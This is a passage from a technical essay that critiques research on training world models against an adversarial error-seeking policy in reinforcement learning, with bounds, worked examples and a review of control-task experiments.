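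The left side is the largest value gap of any policy in $\Pi$, which is the policy player's goal in the game. $M_{\text{err}}$ is the Error-MDP, and $V^*(M_{\text{err}})$ is the largest discounted total of one-step errors that any policy in $\Pi$ can collect. $L_v$ must hold for the model's value function under every policy in $\Pi$.

An error-hunter is then a policy trained on $M_{\text{err}}$. It differs from a planner in more than its reward:

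| | Planner | Error-hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step | Progress on the task | Distance between predicted and real next state |
| Dynamics it moves through | The world model's | The real environment's |
| Cost of trying a step | One prediction | One step on the real system or a trusted simulator |

Because the hunter moves through the real environment, it can enter states that the model treats as unreachable. In Jiang's grid, the hunter gets a reward when it passes through the gate missing from the model. It gets no reward for trying the other wall segments, because the model predicts them correctly, so it still has to try the segments one by one.

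### The theorem runs one way

The paper proves only an upper bound, although it describes finding the worst-case policy and solving the Error-MDP as formally equivalent and claims to prove that maximising model error is the adversary's optimal strategy. The van example shows the difference between the bound and these claims.

| Road | Predicted charge on arrival | True charge | Value gap | Error-hunter's reward |
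|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| South | 45 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The hunter drives north, where the model's value for the trip is exactly right, but the largest value gap is on the south road. A proof of equivalence would need a second inequality showing that a large total of one-step errors forces a large value gap, and the north road is a counterexample to any such inequality. The paper also makes the weaker claim that a policy with a high error total is likely to have a large value gap. That seems reasonable when most of a model's errors push its value estimate in the same direction.

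An incomplete repair of what the hunter finds can do harm. Suppose the developers correct the model's predictions for the climb but not for the descent. The model now predicts 35 points for the north road and 45 for the south, so the planner drives south and arrives with 40 points instead of 50.

An upper bound is still useful when the hunter finds little error. If no policy can collect much error, no policy in $\Pi$ has a large value gap, whatever behavior the task reward produces. A planner that passes its own test gives no such assurance about other policies. However, this assurance requires a hunter close to the best possible policy for the Error-MDP. A learning algorithm that never finds Jiang's gate will report almost no error.

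It also depends on $L_v$. The paper derives a value for $L_v$, but the derivation requires a limit on how strongly the model's next state reacts to the current state, both directly and through the policy's choice of action. A measure of this reaction, multiplied by $\gamma$, must be below 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the condition fails if small differences between states can grow by a little over 1% per step. An inverted pendulum probably violates it, because the pendulum falls faster the further it leans, and most collisions probably do too. A finite $L_v$ may still exist when the condition fails, but the developers would have to find it another way.

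The researchers use another version of the bound when distance between states has no clear meaning. It measures the one-step error as total variation, the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of 0.01 everywhere, the standard bound allows a value gap of 99 out of a possible 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) reduces this to about 50. The standard proof subtracts the same amount of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which model and reality still agree, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to proofs.

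The Error-MDP paper cites this result as evidence that such bounds are tight and that improvements must therefore come from a better training objective. That is only partly fair, because Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is the best linear approximation for very small errors but very loose at large discount factors. Their own bound is exact for one constructed case. The real system stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, while the modeled system moves with probability 0.01 per step into a state with no reward. Every error in that model lowers the predicted value. The result therefore shows how large the value gap can be in the worst case, but gives no minimum gap for any particular policy.

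### Errors that make no difference

Some errors don't need to cancel, because the task never depends on them. The researchers give the example of a system with a television in the background. A model fitted to reproduce its data as well as possible may waste capacity on the picture. The value gap ignores the picture, but the Error-MDP's reward doesn't, because $W$ counts every difference between the predicted and the real next state. The hunter can therefore earn reward by looking at the television for as long as the model fails to reproduce it.

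Which errors matter depends on what the developers will use the model for. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this by defining two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both always give the same sum of a step's expected reward and the expected discounted value of the next state. A model can have wrong transition probabilities and still be value equivalent to the real environment.

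Adding policies or value functions to the set leaves fewer models that pass. With 10 states and 4 actions, 4 suitably different policies and 10 independent value functions are enough to rule out every model except the one with the true transition probabilities. In the van's case, one new requirement would make the cancelling errors matter. If the van needed 65 points at the top of the hill to run a refrigerator, the model would predict that it arrives with 75, but it would arrive with 60.

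Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, built an adversary that respects such cancellations. It works on recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$ and chooses two things: a weight $w(s,a)$ for each recorded state and action, and a value function $V$. The model then tries to minimise the absolute value of

$$\mathcal L(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Bigl[w(s,a)\bigl(\mathbb E_{\tilde s\sim\hat P}[V(\tilde s)]-V(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

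The weights make the recordings resemble what another policy would have encountered. The bracket is the one-step error in value from the derivation above, with its sign reversed. The loss averages these errors before taking the absolute value, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. If the weights match one trip on the north road and $V$ is the charge that the model expects on arrival, the two legs contribute +15 and −15, and the loss is zero.

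This works only if the adversary's choice of weights is limited. An adversary that can put all its weight on the climb, which no complete trip does, gets a loss of 15. With enough freedom, it penalizes every one-step error, as the Error-MDP does. If its choices include the right weights and value functions, the value gap for the policy in question is at most $\gamma$ times the loss. The policy the model recommends then falls short of the truly best policy by at most $2\gamma$ times the loss, because the model's value for each of the two policies can be off by up to $\gamma$ times the loss.

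Voloshin and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional system with linear dynamics and random noise, but allowed it only deterministic models. As they gave it more models to choose from, it found ones that predicted a given policy's value better. It did so by choosing a model with the wrong dynamics, whose errors made up for the missing noise. They point out that a policy optimised in that model would do worse in the real system than one optimised in the model with the right dynamics. A model that predicts one policy's value better can therefore be worse for planning.

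On Cartpole, Voloshin and colleagues' method estimated a policy's value nearly ten times as accurately as a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual approach, which picks the model that makes the recorded data most probable. On a simulated inverted pendulum, they trained policies inside models that penalise states where four learned copies disagree. With few recordings, their method still produced good policies, while the alternatives produced policies worse than the one that had made the recordings. They suspect that the other models were overconfident away from the data and that the policies exploited this.

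However, the method never collects new data. Weighting the recordings differently can't expose errors in states they don't contain, so the method can repair a model but can't search for errors outside the recorded data.

### Choosing where to sample

How well a dataset stands in for the policies is the job of the coverage constant, $\kappa$. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits a state and action, and $d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ the share of the data that comes from there. Then $\kappa$ is the smallest number for which

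$$d_\pi(s,a)\le\kappa\,d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$$

holds for every state, every action and every policy in $\Pi$. The largest value gap is then at most $\gamma L_v\kappa$ times the model's average one-step error on the data.

The constant $\kappa$ can be very large. Discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, while the shares of the data add up to 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 100 even for perfect data. If the environment has 100 cells and $\Pi$ includes a policy that stays in each one, $\kappa$ is close to 10,000 at best. Each mismatch ratio in Ross and Bagnell's bounds applies to a single policy, but $\kappa$ has to hold for all of $\Pi$.

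Developers can't know in advance which states a harmful policy will visit, so the researchers let the model's errors decide where to sample next. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample real transitions from the current data distribution.
2. Train a critic, a neural network that gives each transition a score, to score real next states above the model's predicted ones. The critic's slope has a fixed limit, which makes the largest average difference in scores a measure of the Wasserstein distance.
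3. Update the model so that its predictions get higher scores.
4. Make the next data distribution proportional to the error that the critic reports for each state and action.

The algorithm returns the average of the models from all rounds. The critic's comparison uses the real outcome of the action the system took, which the adversarial perturbations that Agrawal and colleagues trained on did not.

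Two theorems support the algorithm. The first bounds the averaged model's largest value gap, but it assumes that the data in every round covers all of $\Pi$ with the same $\kappa$. Step 4 can violate this assumption because it assigns no samples to states and actions that the model already predicts correctly. If some policy in $\Pi$ visits them, no finite $\kappa$ exists. This may be harmless in that round, but later training can disturb predictions that are no longer checked.

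The second theorem, on convergence, treats the algorithm as a game in which a model player minimises the average one-step error and a data player maximises that error minus a penalty for straying from a reference distribution. If each player's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, their average choices approach a point where neither could gain by changing alone. The remaining gap is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$, so if regret grows like $\sqrt T$, halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

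The proof requires a model that can adjust each probability directly. A neural network adjusts weights that each affect many predictions, so the problem loses the convexity the proof requires. The proof also lets the data player choose any distribution over states and actions, whereas a robot can sample only the states and actions its policies reach. The players compete over one-step error, so convergence doesn't show whether the errors they remove would have changed a plan.

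### A hunter that also has to do the job

In practice, the researchers worried that a pure error-hunter would study things like the chaotic movements of a robot that has already fallen over. They therefore ask for the policy that collects the most error while still earning at least a minimum reward on the task. Their implementation turns this minimum into a mixed reward,

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\,r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\Bigl[D(s,a,s')-\mathbb E_{s''\sim\hat P}\,D(s,a,s'')\Bigr],$$

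where $D$ is the critic's score and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the task. With $\alpha$ at zero, this is the pure hunter. With a large $\alpha$, it is an ordinary learner that gets a small bonus for surprises.

The task reward here is what the policy earns in the real environment. A plan that looks good in the model but fails in reality earns little of this reward, so the mixed reward steers the hunter away from the errors that a planner exploits. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. Of the four invented plans A to D, the planner's test finds B, a pure error-hunter finds D, and an equal mix of value and error leads to C, the good plan whose value the model underestimates.

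### The experiments

The first, illustrative experiment uses a square room one unit wide, with the start on the left and the goal on the right. A wall with a gap a tenth of a unit wide in the middle divides the room, and wind in and around the gap pushes the agent down. The first model, trained on random movements, was inaccurate in this area. The critic located the errors at the wall and in the windy passage, and the next rounds sampled there. The final model predicted the wind correctly.

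An ordinary planner would probably have found the wind too, because the start is level with the gap and the shortest route in a model without walls goes straight through the gap. The planner would have missed the rest of the wall, but that matters only for other starting points. The experiment therefore shows that the hunter finds errors, but not that a hunter was needed to find the important one.

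The second experiment used five simulated control tasks. The researchers biased the initial data to contain few transitions from what they call high-sensitivity regions, such as ground contact, wall collisions and joints at their limits. They then compared the models' errors over the whole range of states and actions, and in those regions alone. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over five runs.

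| Task | Sensitive regions, baseline | Sensitive regions, error-hunting | Everywhere, baseline | Everywhere, error-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

Errors in the sensitive regions were 1.55 to 2.2 times smaller with error-hunting. On Pendulum, the model paid for this with larger errors elsewhere.

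The baseline was fitted only to the biased initial data, while the model trained with the adversary also received new samples. Some of that model's advantage must therefore come from having data where the baseline had little. A fairer baseline would have received the same number of new samples, chosen at random or by a planner. The simulator could also start from any state, so the adversary didn't have to reach the sensitive regions first, as it would on a real robot.

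Giving the newly sampled transitions too much extra weight in training also reduced the improvement. On Hopper, the researchers set a limit on that weight. With a limit of 3, the error in the sensitive regions was 0.077, and with a limit of 10 it was 0.119, not far below the baseline's 0.140.

The third experiment comes closest to comparing the two objectives. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up first, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. Both methods used the same network design and collected a million real steps with a policy trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The baseline's policy was trained on task reward alone, and the error-hunting method's policy on an equal mix of task reward and model error. The error-hunting method then fitted a second model to its collected data by likelihood,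 much like the baseline's, and used it as the final simulator. Most of the difference between the two simulators should therefore come from the reward that guided data collection.

The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch inside each simulator and ran it in the real environment. Policies from the error-hunting simulator came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks. Policies from the baseline simulator did so only on the simplest task, balancing a pole that starts upright, and achieved little on the other three. The results are averages over five runs.

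This baseline used data from a reward-seeking policy, not a planner that searches the model. The researchers say the policy learned from real transitions, so model errors never attracted it. Once it could hold a pendulum upright, it would have spent much of its time there and recorded little about the rest of the swing. A new policy trained from scratch in the resulting simulator has to learn the whole swing, and can exploit any simulator errors it meets along the way.

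The next step in the deployed-planner test would have been to repair the simulator with data from that failed policy. The experiment stopped before that step, so it doesn't show whether a few such rounds would have caught up. It also didn't include a policy rewarded only for finding model error, since half of the winning policy's reward was for the task. The experiment does support an idea close to Ross and Bagnell's, that data from a policy that does well needs to be mixed with data from another source.

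The million steps would be a serious obstacle outside a simulator. At the paper's limit of 200 steps per attempt, they make up 5,000 attempts, which would take a robot about 83 hours at a minute each. During those attempts, the policy earns extra reward wherever the machine behaves in a way its model didn't predict. Abbeel and Ng ruled out this kind of exploration for their helicopter.
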